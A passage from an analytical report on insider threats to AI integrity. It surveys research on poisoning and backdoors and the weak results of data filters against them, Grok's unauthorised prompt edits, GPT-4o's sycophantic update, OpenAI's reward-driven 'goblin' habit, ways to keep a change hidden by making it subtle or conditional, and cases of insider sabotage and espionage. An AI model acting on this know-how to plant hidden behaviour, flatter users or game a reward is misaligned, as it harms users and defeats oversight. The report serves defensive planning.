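| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.129 |

The p-value is the probability of finding a trend at least this strong if model size made no difference. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the first two trends are statistically significant and the third is not. If the logarithm is the natural one, a model ten times as large would score about 0.15 higher for harmful compliance on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a noticeable but not dramatic difference.

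The Gemma-2 series showed the opposite trend, with larger versions apparently less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues suggest that its smallest version may be unusually susceptible, which would make the larger ones look resistant by comparison. Without Gemma-2, the trend for the code backdoor also becomes significant after most rounds of training. But there is no obvious reason to leave the series out, since a developer cannot assume that its own model will follow the majority.

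When the same researchers tested several of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked up almost the maximum political bias, but most of the models did not learn the code backdoor from up to 100 poisoned examples. GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well at the highest dose. At least at these doses, a political slant therefore seems easier to teach than a conditional change in how a model writes code.

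OpenAI's automatic checks detected and disabled some of the harmful models. Those checks protect a service the company sells to outside customers. An employee who can fine-tune a model directly might not have to pass them, so a developer should find out whether its internal training goes through the same checks.

The number of examples needed to change a model is probably the most useful part of these findings for an inventory. A vendor's rater who can add a hundred examples to a small fine-tuning set without review may be able to shift a model's politics. A developer can count how many examples each contributor supplies and review anyone who could supply that many alone.

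### Poison that looks like ordinary text

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that one model can pass misalignment to another through sequences of numbers. The researchers made one model misaligned, had it generate the sequences, removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. This effect, called subliminal learning, had looked like a limited threat because it generally failed when the two models came from different families.

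In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) got round this limit. Their poisoned data was a set of short, ordinary-looking answers to everyday questions, written by a model with a hidden preference for one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They removed answers that visibly favoured the target. Other models trained on the remaining data still tended to pick up the preference. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, picked it up from data written by Google's Gemma-3.

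The researchers then tested 11 defences that work on the data before training. One used an AI judge given details of how the attack worked and which target it favoured, much more than most defenders would know. It flagged at most 5.8% of the samples in any poisoned dataset. Another used a different model to rewrite every answer.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target when the researchers asked for its favourite in a category, such as its favourite religion. For the comparison column, they removed a random tenth of the data. Models trained on clean data rarely named the target.

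| Hidden preference | Comparison | After the informed AI judge | After rewriting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Draganov and colleagues call even the strongest of these defences marginally effective. This is fair for the judge but slightly understates the effect of rewriting, which cut the figure for Stalin by three quarters. With the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, rewriting reduced the figure for Reagan from 78% to 24%. Rewriting still left a clear preference in most cases, so a developer could not rely on it alone.

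The judge did much better against other attacks. It caught every sample in two datasets from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025), a paper on how innocuous-looking examples can change a model's general conduct. One dataset contains facts about Hitler and leads a model to adopt a Hitler persona, and the other is about Israeli dishes. A filter based on unusual word frequencies caught every sample in the Hitler dataset but none in the other. Both filters were given details of the attack, so these results don't show how well a less informed defender would do. Simpler versions without those details still caught every sample of a conventional backdoor with an odd trigger word. Data filters are therefore worth having, but a clean result doesn't prove the data is safe.

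*Phantom Transfer* also complicates the finding about fixed numbers. Draganov and colleagues compared a dataset of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples with one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Both were 40% poisoned, and the attack worked equally well with each. The researchers conclude that the share of poisoned samples, rather than their number, determines whether their attack succeeds.

The two findings may be compatible. Clean documents hardly ever contain a backdoor's rare trigger, so they don't teach the model to respond to it differently. They do work against a general preference, because all the clean examples train the model to give its usual answers. Neither team tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, the share of poisoned examples in the training data would matter for broad changes, while the number of them would matter for narrow ones.

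If that is right, the two kinds of change need different levels of access. An outsider might get a few hundred documents into a web dataset and plant a crude trigger. Someone using the *Phantom Transfer* method to give a model a covert preference would probably need to supply a large part of a fine-tuning set. The main experiments used only poisoned data. An ordinary rater would find it difficult to control that much of the data, but a vendor that supplies whole datasets, or an engineer who chooses which dataset to use, would not.

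The strength of the effect was also hard to predict. With data from the same source, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of answers and Catholicism in 12%, while the newer Gemma-4-12B named Reagan in 6%. An insider would have to test the attack on the target model to know whether it had worked, and those tests might leave a record.

Draganov and colleagues did not measure whether human reviewers could notice anything the automatic filters missed, though the samples looked harmless to the researchers. Their data also trained models to be brief, so the attack may not suit a model whose developer wants long answers. Naming a favourite religion is a mild change, and the experiments did not test whether the hidden preference would affect a model's behaviour in a more consequential task.

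### Whether later training removes the change

A model usually goes through more training after someone has poisoned its data, and this might weaken the effect. *Sleeper Agents* is the main evidence that a backdoor can survive this training. When Souly and colleagues continued to train their English-to-German models on clean data, the backdoor weakened slowly over at least 1,700 steps. The speed varied with how they had originally mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures and so drew no general rule.

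They did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. One study they cite found that gibberish backdoors survived two common forms of post-training, but its models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on less data than is normal for their size.

Whether a backdoor survives later training matters most when an outsider poisons public web data, because that poison has to survive everything the developer does afterwards. An insider can often choose a later point. If someone alters the last fine-tuning set before release, no further training follows unless the developer later updates the model. Evidence that clean training gradually removes backdoors is therefore much less reassuring about insiders than about outsiders.

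### From a simple backdoor to a model with an aim

Producing gibberish on cue is very different from working steadily for someone's benefit. Banerjee and Aarne consider basic backdoors already technically feasible, but think current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for a sophisticated secret loyalty. That judgement could quickly go out of date as models change, but the poisoning experiments are consistent with it. Betley and colleagues describe the harm in emergent misalignment as diffuse and not directed at any goal, and the models in *Phantom Transfer* acquired a preference but showed no sign of a plan to act on it.

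Someone who wants to do harm may not need a model with a plan. The behaviour in *Sleeper Agents* was a simple rule about when to write vulnerable code, but in a widely used coding assistant it could expose many customers to attack. The insider could leave the planning to people, who would wait for the flawed code to appear and then exploit it.

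## Estimating how fast a change takes effect and how far it spreads

The damage from flawed code or a slanted answer depends partly on how long the change lasts and how many people use the system in that time. The first of four intervals runs from when someone gets access to when they make the change, and the second runs from then until the change first affects users. The third ends when someone able to act learns that the behaviour is wrong, and the fourth ends when every user is back on a trusted version. Defenders want the first two intervals to be long, because users aren't harmed until the change reaches them, and the last two to be short.

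### The Grok edit of 14 May 2025

Grok replies to questions publicly on the social network X, so anyone could see what the unauthorised edit of May 2025 did. The times below are Pacific.

- Wednesday 14 May, about 3:15 AM: someone changed the prompt of the Grok account on X.
- Wednesday, for several hours: Grok brought up "white genocide", the unfounded claim that South Africa's white farmers are victims of an organised campaign of killing, in reply to unrelated questions. Users had asked about HBO's changes of name, a baseball player's pay and a wrestling match. According to Newsday (2025), the computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photo from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got an answer about attacks on farmers.
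- Later on Wednesday: the replies stopped, and someone deleted many of them, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports.
- Thursday 15 May: Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust.
- Thursday, late evening: xAI published an explanation, having ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) appeared at 9:50 PM, so the explanation came less than 43 hours after the edit.

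xAI said that the edit broke its policies and that whoever made it had bypassed the existing review of prompt changes. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. It also promised a team that would watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems had missed.

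xAI left out a good deal. It did not name the person responsible, and Engadget noted that it was silent on what had happened to the staff involved. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* adds that xAI did not explain how an unauthorised person could have such access, or why nobody noticed at first. The company gave the time of the edit almost to the minute but no time for its discovery or reversal, and no count of the replies affected. Outsiders therefore know that the faulty replies lasted a few hours, but not how xAI spent those hours.

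It is not certain that an employee made the edit. Newsday attributes it to one, and xAI's promise of stricter checks on employees suggests the same, but the company's description of the edit did not mention anyone. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* suggests that Musk himself, who had been posting about South Africa that week, may have made it, but says there is no proof.

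xAI also did not clarify whether the edit caused the Holocaust reply. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that it might have, because the altered prompt reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives in general. The wording of that prompt comes from Grok, however, and Platformer rightly warns that a chatbot's account of its own instructions is unreliable.

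Golbeck thought someone had written the answer in, because chatbots normally vary their replies and these made nearly identical points. She also thought the person had made a mistake that caused the answer to come up far more often than intended. If she is right, the edit was short-lived largely because of that mistake.

### Whom xAI blamed in February and July 2025

The February edit, which told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, was much narrower. Users found it by asking Grok to share its thought process. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". According to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), he also said that the employee had meant to help, that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the edit as soon as users pointed it out.

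Reversing the edit may not have fully restored Grok's earlier behaviour. The Decoder reports that in tests in April, Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI maintained that the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspects fine-tuning or another hidden control, but a routine model update or a change in the sources Grok found could also explain the missing criticism.

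Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account of the July incident, in which the company blamed a software update that accidentally restored a set of outdated instructions at about 11 PM on 7 July. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to echo extremists. Staff noticed the results the next morning, and xAI disabled the chatbot at about 3 PM, after the update had been live for 16 hours.

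By then, Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, states that Grok repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour. Staff had to remove instructions one after another and test the results to find the lines responsible, which helps explain why xAI took several hours to act on a problem it had already noticed.

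xAI's explanation for July may be incomplete. Musk had first said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", which puts part of the blame on users. Czopek also points out that over the preceding weekend, xAI had openly changed its published prompt to tell Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Experts told her that Grok's training, including its instructions, had probably played a role. xAI nevertheless assured members of Congress in August that the cause was "a bug, plain and simple", according to Jewish Insider.

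None of these accounts mentions an outside examiner who saw xAI's logs. In February, xAI confirmed what users had found. In May, CNBC and Gizmodo saw the off-topic replies, which establishes the behaviour but not who caused it. In July, xAI did not answer Czopek's questions about its response, and the reply to Congress came from the company's head of legal affairs. The dates of Grok's public posts give some support to xAI's timings, but the explanations of the causes come only from xAI.

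The July episode also came less than eight weeks after xAI promised stricter review. This time a code update introduced the troublesome instructions. Publishing a prompt offers limited protection if other software can add instructions to it, and a reviewer who reads only the published prompt would miss those additions.

### An authorised update that OpenAI withdrew

Changes to a model's weights usually reach the public more slowly than prompt edits, but the final rollout can still be quick. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an authorised update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that began rolling out on Thursday 24 April 2025 and was complete on Friday. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger.

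OpenAI watched early use for two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night, its staff changed the system prompt to reduce the harm while they prepared a full rollback. The rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduces a 29 April message from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that all free users were back on the old version but paid users were not. ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time.

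Detection took about three days and reversal about two, so the whole episode lasted about five days. That is close to the fastest an organisation could expect to detect and reverse a change to a model, because OpenAI knew which update it had released and had the previous version ready.

The update had also passed OpenAI's checks. Automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results. OpenAI suspects that the problem came from a combination of changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An insider could exploit the same weakness, since a trial that measures whether users are pleased is unlikely to catch a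 change that pleases them.

### Slower discoveries in 2026

Two well-documented cases from 2026 also involved authorised changes and took longer to resolve. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's coding assistant to three separate changes.

| Change to Claude Code | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less thinking before each answer, by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
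| A fault that discarded the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| A prompt instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic had announced the new default in the product itself, and much of the 34-day delay came from persisting with a trade-off that users disliked, so the 34 days are not really a detection time. The fault involving earlier reasoning is closer to a hidden change. It affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and it got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments made the fault hard to reproduce.

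The prompt instruction had shown no problems in several weeks of internal testing. One test in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop in performance. The four days may understate how long such an edit would normally last, because Anthropic found the drop while already investigating other complaints. It had received the first reports in early March but struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback.

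The other case concerns training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Staff first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, but this did not seem alarming. A second investigation found the cause only after GPT-5.4, around March 2026. The cause was a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned the creatures.

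OpenAI was already training its next model, GPT-5.5, when it found the cause. The new model had the same habit, so OpenAI suppressed it by adding an instruction to its coding tool, Codex. A fault in training can therefore pass into a later model, and removing the original source won't fix that model.

This case involved an accidental reward, not poisoned data, so it is only a rough guide to deliberate tampering. OpenAI might have acted faster if the habit had been dangerous. But a poisoner would choose something harder to find than the word "goblin", which anyone can count.

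### Plausible ranges for the four times

The table combines these cases with estimates where there is no figure from an incident. The second column covers late changes to a model, such as an altered fine-tuning set, and the third covers data that enters earlier in training.

| Interval | Prompt edit | Fine-tuned update | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to edit | Minutes to days (estimate) | Hours to weeks (estimate) | Minutes for a web page; days to weeks for an insider (estimate) |
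| Edit to effect | Seconds to hours (estimate) | About a day to ten weeks or more (GPT-4o) | Weeks to many months (estimate) |
| Effect to detection | Hours if conspicuous (Grok); days or longer if subtle (Claude Code) | About three days if conspicuous (GPT-4o); months if subtle (estimate) | Months (goblins), possibly never |
| Detection to rollback | Minutes to a day (estimate; several hours for Grok in July) | One to two days (GPT-4o) | About a day to restore an older model; weeks to months to train a clean one (estimate) |

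A prompt edit may be a single sentence, so someone can make it in minutes, and it takes effect from the next conversation. Finding a way around a review could add days, and waiting for a scheduled release could add hours. A defender can restore a saved prompt just as quickly. xAI was delayed in July because it didn't know which instructions were at fault.

Preparing and perhaps testing the examples for a fine-tuned update could take an insider anywhere from an afternoon to several weeks. An engineer who can release a model without anyone else's help may then need only a day, which is how long OpenAI's rollout took. Someone who can alter only the data has to wait for the next update. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, or about one every ten weeks. If they were evenly spaced, someone who altered the data at a random time would wait five weeks on average,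 and longer if OpenAI had already finalized the data for the next update.

Poisoned pre-training data takes the longest to have an effect, because the developer must first finish pre-training the model, then shape its behaviour and test it. An outsider can publish a web page in minutes but cannot choose when a developer collects it. An insider may first spend days or weeks studying the data filters. If a model is poisoned, replacing it with an older one might take about a day, as the GPT-4o rollback did, but only if the older model is clean and still good enough to use.

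### Counting the affected replies

Only the last two intervals determine how many replies a change affects. A simple formula gives the number:

affected replies = replies per hour × share of replies affected × share of users on the changed version × (hours to detect + hours to reverse)

Suppose a chatbot sends 2,000,000 replies an hour, and an edit that reaches every user alters 5% of the replies. If the company takes six hours to notice the edit and one more to reverse it, the edit affects 2,000,000 × 5% × 100% × (6 + 1) = 700,000 replies. The table compares this with three other cases for the same chatbot.

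| Case | Share of replies affected | Share of users | Hours to detect + reverse | Affected replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous edit, all users | 5% | 100% | 6 + 1 | 700,000 |
| Same edit, 1% of users | 5% | 1% | 6 + 1 | 7,000 |
| Same edit, 1% of users, slower detection | 5% | 1% | 20 + 1 | 21,000 |
| Subtle change, all users | 0.1% | 100% | 2,880 + 24 | 5,808,000 |

Releasing a change to 1% of users first reduces the number of affected replies, but it also leaves fewer people to notice a problem. If one affected reply in 10,000 leads to a complaint, the full release produces ten complaints an hour and the small one produces one every ten hours. Detection could therefore quite plausibly take 20 hours, but by then the small release would have affected only 3% as many replies as the original 700,000. It would have to go unnoticed for about 29 days to affect as many. The advantage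 is lost if the company widens the release after a day because nobody has complained, since the edit then reaches everyone.

The subtle change in the last row lasts 120 days, about as long as OpenAI took to find the cause of the goblins after first clearly seeing them. It alters one reply in a thousand, compared with one in twenty for the conspicuous edit, but affects more than eight times as many replies in total.

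The formula assumes that the share of affected replies stays constant, but it often changes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault in August 2025 that sent some requests to the wrong servers. It first affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. A change in how the company distributed its traffic then made the problem worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August (InfoQ, 2025). An estimate based on the initial share would have been twenty times too low for that hour. When the share changes this much, it is better to calculate each hour or day separately and add the results.

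A smaller deployer can use the same formula but should be careful about assuming Grok's detection time. Suppose the retailer's shopping assistant sends 3,000 replies an hour, and a false returns policy affects 2% of them. Each customer sees only one conversation and may assume the policy is real, so the retailer might need five days to notice. If the reversal then takes an hour, the total is 3,000 × 2% × 100% × (120 + 1) = 7,260 wrong answers. Cutting the reversal to a minute would prevent only about 60 of them, while noticing a day earlier would prevent 1,440.

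### Why speed and concealment pull against each other

People noticed Grok's behaviour within hours because it was absurd and public, and many of them saw it at once. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reports that in July, Grok's account credited "the millions of users on X" with helping xAI identify problems quickly. An insider who wants to influence a large audience quickly will usually create many witnesses. Platformer cites two computer scientists who saw editing the prompt as the way to change a chatbot's output extremely fast, with no regard for the effect on the rest of the system.

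An insider can avoid attention by making the change small, so that it resembles ordinary variation, or conditional, so that few people encounter it. Both reduce the effect each hour, so the insider needs the change to last longer, which gives others more time to find it. A backdoor trained into the model also takes longer to prepare and test.

Conditional behaviour is hard to notice partly because averages hide it. Users who had chosen the Nerdy personality received 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, but those responses contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Goblins therefore came up about 78 times as often per response with that personality as without it. Anyone looking only at the overall figure would have seen a modest increase in an unusual word and had no reason to connect it with one setting.

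The condition didn't hold completely, though. As mentions of the creatures increased under the Nerdy personality during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. If an insider trains a model to behave differently in one setting, the behaviour may spread to others, where more people can see it. Defenders can't rely on this, because the backdoored models in Souly and colleagues' experiments behaved normally when the trigger was absent.

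A narrow prompt edit partly avoids the trade-off between speed and concealment. The February instruction to Grok took effect without training and concerned a single subject. Users discovered it only because they asked the chatbot to explain itself. A similar instruction could last much longer in an assistant whose reasoning is hidden from users. Even colleagues with access to the prompt might overlook it, since the system prompts of popular chatbots run from 2,300 to 27,000 words, according to in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»* (2026).

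## Judging who might do it, and what vetting can achieve

Making a harmful change that is hard to notice takes effort, so an organisation also has to consider who would bother to do it. Almost no one with access would do harm on purpose. Motive is hard to observe, but considering it can help an organisation decide what to protect first, because an angry employee and a foreign intelligence service usually want different things from the same system.

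### What each motive makes likely

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers of AI integrity and rate insiders as moderately likely. The two groups overlap, since an intelligence service may recruit an employee. They name foreign recruitment, ideology and personal grievance as insiders' motives. The table adds money, coercion and loyalty. Its middle column is a judgement about what would serve each person's aim, because there are too few known cases to base it on counts.

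| Motive | Most likely act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grievance | Damage, or a leak | The person wants the employer to suffer, and crude damage needs little preparation |
| Ideology | Alteration, or a leak | A slanted answer can spread the person's views to many users |
| Money | Theft | Data and trade secrets have buyers; altered behaviour seldom pays directly |
| Coercion | Whatever the outsider demands | The person wants the pressure to stop |
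| Recruitment by a state | Theft, or alteration of a system that a rival depends on | A state can wait, and can supply skills that the insider lacks |
| Loyalty to an employer or leader | Alteration | The person thinks the change helps, and may see nothing wrong in it |

Loyalty is the easiest of these motives to overlook. When Grok ignored sources critical of Elon Musk in February 2025, an xAI co-founder said the employee responsible had meant to help. If so, a search for disgruntled staff would have missed that employee. Loyal employees could also willingly help an executive make a secret change.

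A state can steal a rival's model to get a copy of it, but it also has a reason to alter the model, because doing so can make the rival's equipment fail. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone that works normally in tests but does not engage targets carrying a certain marker. This motive gives a state little reason to tamper with a system like a retailer's shopping assistant. Banerjee and Aarne also note that a state may hold back from attacking American companies because it risks retaliation if caught.

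One person may have several motives. An engineer with debts and a grudge might accept money from a foreign intelligence service and think of it as revenge. Martin and Mercer therefore compare insiders on other characteristics too, including how deliberately they act, how far an outsider directs them, how well they hide what they do, and how much access and skill they have. An organisation can check access in its permission settings and make a fair guess at skill, but it will rarely know the rest until it investigates.

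The prospect of prison presumably deters some people, but Banerjee and Aarne point out that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies only where a foreign government is involved. In other cases, prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the two researchers know of no court that has applied it to an employee who subverted a model through legitimate access.

### Whether money is a reason to alter a model

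Banerjee and Aarne leave criminal gangs off their list of main threats. They argue that altering a model earns little compared with stealing weights or data, or locking a company's files for ransom, and takes more skill than the payoff justifies.

They consider one way to profit. If investment funds rely on language models for analysis, an attacker could buy certain shares, train a model to be too optimistic about them, and sell once the funds have pushed up the price. They think this is unattractive because nobody can predict how far a model will sway real trades, regulators look for unusual dealing, and the attacker has to time the purchases to match the change in the model. Timing is a serious problem because altered fine-tuning data may take weeks to reach users.

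The argument works well for the training of advanced models, which Banerjee and Aarne were writing about, but it fails for a deployed assistant that can spend money, because someone can misuse one without knowing anything about machine learning. Suppose one of the retailer's six people with full technical access tells the assistant overnight to grant every refund and raises the limit from $50 to $500. If accomplices then file 60 false claims for the full amount, they collect 60 × $500 = $30,000 by morning.

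Outsiders have already paid staff to change how a commercial system treats people. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six people with bribing Amazon employees and contractors to help certain sellers, for example by restoring suspended accounts. Some defendants later pleaded guilty. The case did not involve an AI model, but a seller who would pay for a restored account might also pay to have a shopping assistant recommend its products.

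The ranking also groups attacks by the attacker's motive, which may differ from the insider's. For example, a state with a strategic aim can pay an engineer who cares only about the money. A developer should therefore take bribery seriously even if it agrees that gangs have little interest in its training data.

### The sabotaged training at ByteDance

The closest known case of an insider sabotaging model training happened at ByteDance. In October 2024 the company confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training in a research project, and that it had dismissed him in August. It said the incident had not affected its commercial products or large language models, and that it had informed his university and industry bodies.

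Posts on Chinese social media went further, claiming that the intern had disrupted training on more than 8,000 chips and cost ByteDance tens of millions of dollars. The company called such claims seriously exaggerated. It did not confirm another story, that he had been angry about how his team shared out its computing resources.

In November 2024 Chinese media reported that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. The sum seems to support the company's view that the rumours were exaggerated, though a company might claim less than it lost if the defendant could never pay the full amount. The lawsuit contains only ByteDance's claims, so it does not settle what happened.

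The facts ByteDance confirmed suggest that he did damage, but not that he tried to give a model hidden behaviour. They are still alarming for a developer that reserves its strictest checks for senior staff. Banerjee and Aarne likewise warn that junior researchers and engineers work directly on training data and weights but attract less attention than an executive would.

### The hidden recorder at OpenAI

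A more recent case, so far only alleged, concerns eavesdropping. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a charge of intercepting oral communications against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025. According to the complaint, OpenAI staff found a recorder on 30 September 2026 behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, where Alfozan had no authority to attend meetings. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it in about two days earlier.

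Gioino (2026) reports in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* that the complaint also alleges that he had asked an internal AI tool weeks earlier where the company usually met outside partners. Cameras showed him near the room on ten days in September. On 5 October a newly installed camera inside the room recorded him looking behind the television.

OpenAI dismissed the employee and said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI*. The statement is reassuring about the weights, but OpenAI made it in the week the charge became public, and prosecutors have since described much more material.

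World Journal's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴* reports that a grand jury indicted Alfozan on 27 October. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which draws on the Financial Times, describes a later filing in which prosecutors claimed that his laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings of dozens of meetings over three weeks in September. They also said he had photographed a confidential document about a deal and been in contact with Saudi officials, including the communications minister. His lawyers replied that the government had shown no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence, and described him as an over-curious tinkerer.

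A judge refused Alfozan bail in October. Metz and Mekelburg, in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, report that the judge was troubled by the Saudi consulate's offer to pay the whole bond. On 24 November the same judge ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Prosecutors had said the week before that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. But they told the hearing that investigators had found 540 recordings on one device and trade-secret material on his computer. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. The court has set his trial for 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

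Nobody has alleged that he altered a model. If the account is right, the recordings began well before the search that found the device, and a recorder built around a $24 circuit board captured conversations that his job gave him no access to. Martin and Mercer say that insiders typically gain more access than their job gives them. An inventory based on permissions would not show this kind of access.

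The case also shows how hard it is to judge motive. Even after investigators examined his phone and laptop, the two sides still disagree about why he would have done it. An employer deciding whether to hire him would have known far less, and would have seen an impressive record, with degrees from MIT and Berkeley and five years as an engineer at Meta.

### Theft from Google and jobs under false names

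Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while building ties with Chinese technology companies. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The conviction makes his case much firmer evidence than the OpenAI allegations, but he stole information and did not change how Google's systems worked.

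Unlike Ding and Alfozan, impostor hires deceive the employer before their first day. North Korea has placed many remote IT workers in foreign companies this way. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an American, to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies. These schemes exist mainly to earn wages for the North Korean government, though some workers have stolen data and demanded money for it.

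KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, described in July 2024 how it had hired one of them as a software engineer. Using an American's stolen identity and a photograph altered with AI, he passed a background check and four video interviews. KnowBe4 noticed only when malware began to load on the laptop it had sent him.

The background check failed because it confirmed that an American with that name had a clean record, but not that the applicant was that American. An employer can close much of this gap by meeting a new hire in person before granting access, comparing their face with the original identity document, and making sure that the person who starts work is the person it interviewed. Travel is a small expense when hiring someone who will be able to change a model or a system prompt. A company should ask its contractors' employers to do the same checks, because an impostor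 at a data vendor could also reach the training data.

The well-known cases of North Korean impostors have not involved altered AI models, perhaps because the impostors were interested in wages. An impostor who gets a machine-learning job has the same access as an honest engineer in the same job.

### What incident statistics count

Published statistics on insiders are less useful than they sound. Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security services, reported in 2024 that people inside the organisation were involved in 35% of confirmed data breaches. But 73% of those internal breaches were errors, such as an email sent to the wrong person. Without the errors, insiders were involved in about 9% of breaches (35% × 27%), and that figure doesn't measure how often they altered systems.

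The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, uses a much broader definition. Its 2025 study, which the insider-risk software company DTEX paid for, counted 7,868 incidents. Negligent or mistaken staff caused 55% of them and malicious insiders 25%. In the remaining 20%, an outsider had stolen someone's login or tricked them into giving it away. Verizon would normally class those cases as external, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

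Ponemon also studies only organisations that have already had an insider incident. Its results may help such organisations see which kinds are common, but they cannot be used to estimate how likely an ordinary company is to have one. Both reports predate 2026, and both come from or rely on companies that benefit when customers worry about security. The numbers may still be right, but this is a reason to check the definition behind the headline figure before repeating it.

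Neither report has a category for altered AI models. There is public evidence of only three cases of insiders deliberately altering AI systems, which is too few to calculate a rate. They are the ByteDance case and the two unauthorised edits to Grok in February and May 2025. xAI never named the person behind the May edit.

The true number is probably higher, because all three cases were conspicuous enough for someone to notice. Martin and Mercer warn that organisations tend to treat a lack of evidence as evidence that nothing happened. Sabotage of an AI system is also harder to recognise, because Reese and colleagues found that models can develop weaknesses similar to backdoors by themselves when they learn misleading shortcuts from ordinary data. A company that discovers such a weakness may assume, sometimes correctly, that it was accidental.

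For planning, it is safer to assume that deliberate alteration is rare but possible at any organisation, and to base spending on the potential damage. Careless changes are far more common, so a control that stops both is usually worth more than one that stops only deliberate alteration.

### Measures before a person is trusted

Martin and Mercer divide personnel security into three parts.

| Part | When it applies | Examples from Martin and Mercer |
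|---|---|---|
| Pre-trust measures | Before the organisation grants access | Checks of identity, qualifications and criminal records; interviews; psychological tests |
| In-trust measures | While the person has access | Access controls, reporting channels, oversight by managers, exit procedures |
| Foundations | All the time | Leadership, security culture, incentives, clear responsibility, planning for incidents |

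The first part checks facts about the applicant's past and tries to predict their future conduct. Checking facts works fairly well. A false degree or an invented employer is a good reason not to give someone control of a training run.

Predictions of who might do it are much weaker. Martin and Mercer report that narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others) are associated with only a slightly higher risk of insider behaviour, and that practitioners still struggle to find reliable warning signs. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a shorter article for the British defence think tank RUSI, they concede that many personnel-security practices have little solid evidence behind them. This admission is significant because Martin once ran the British government's authority on the subject.

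Even a good test works poorly when betrayal is rare. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) shows why, using an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people that includes ten spies. An employer can set a fairly accurate test to catch most of the spies or to spare most of the loyal staff.

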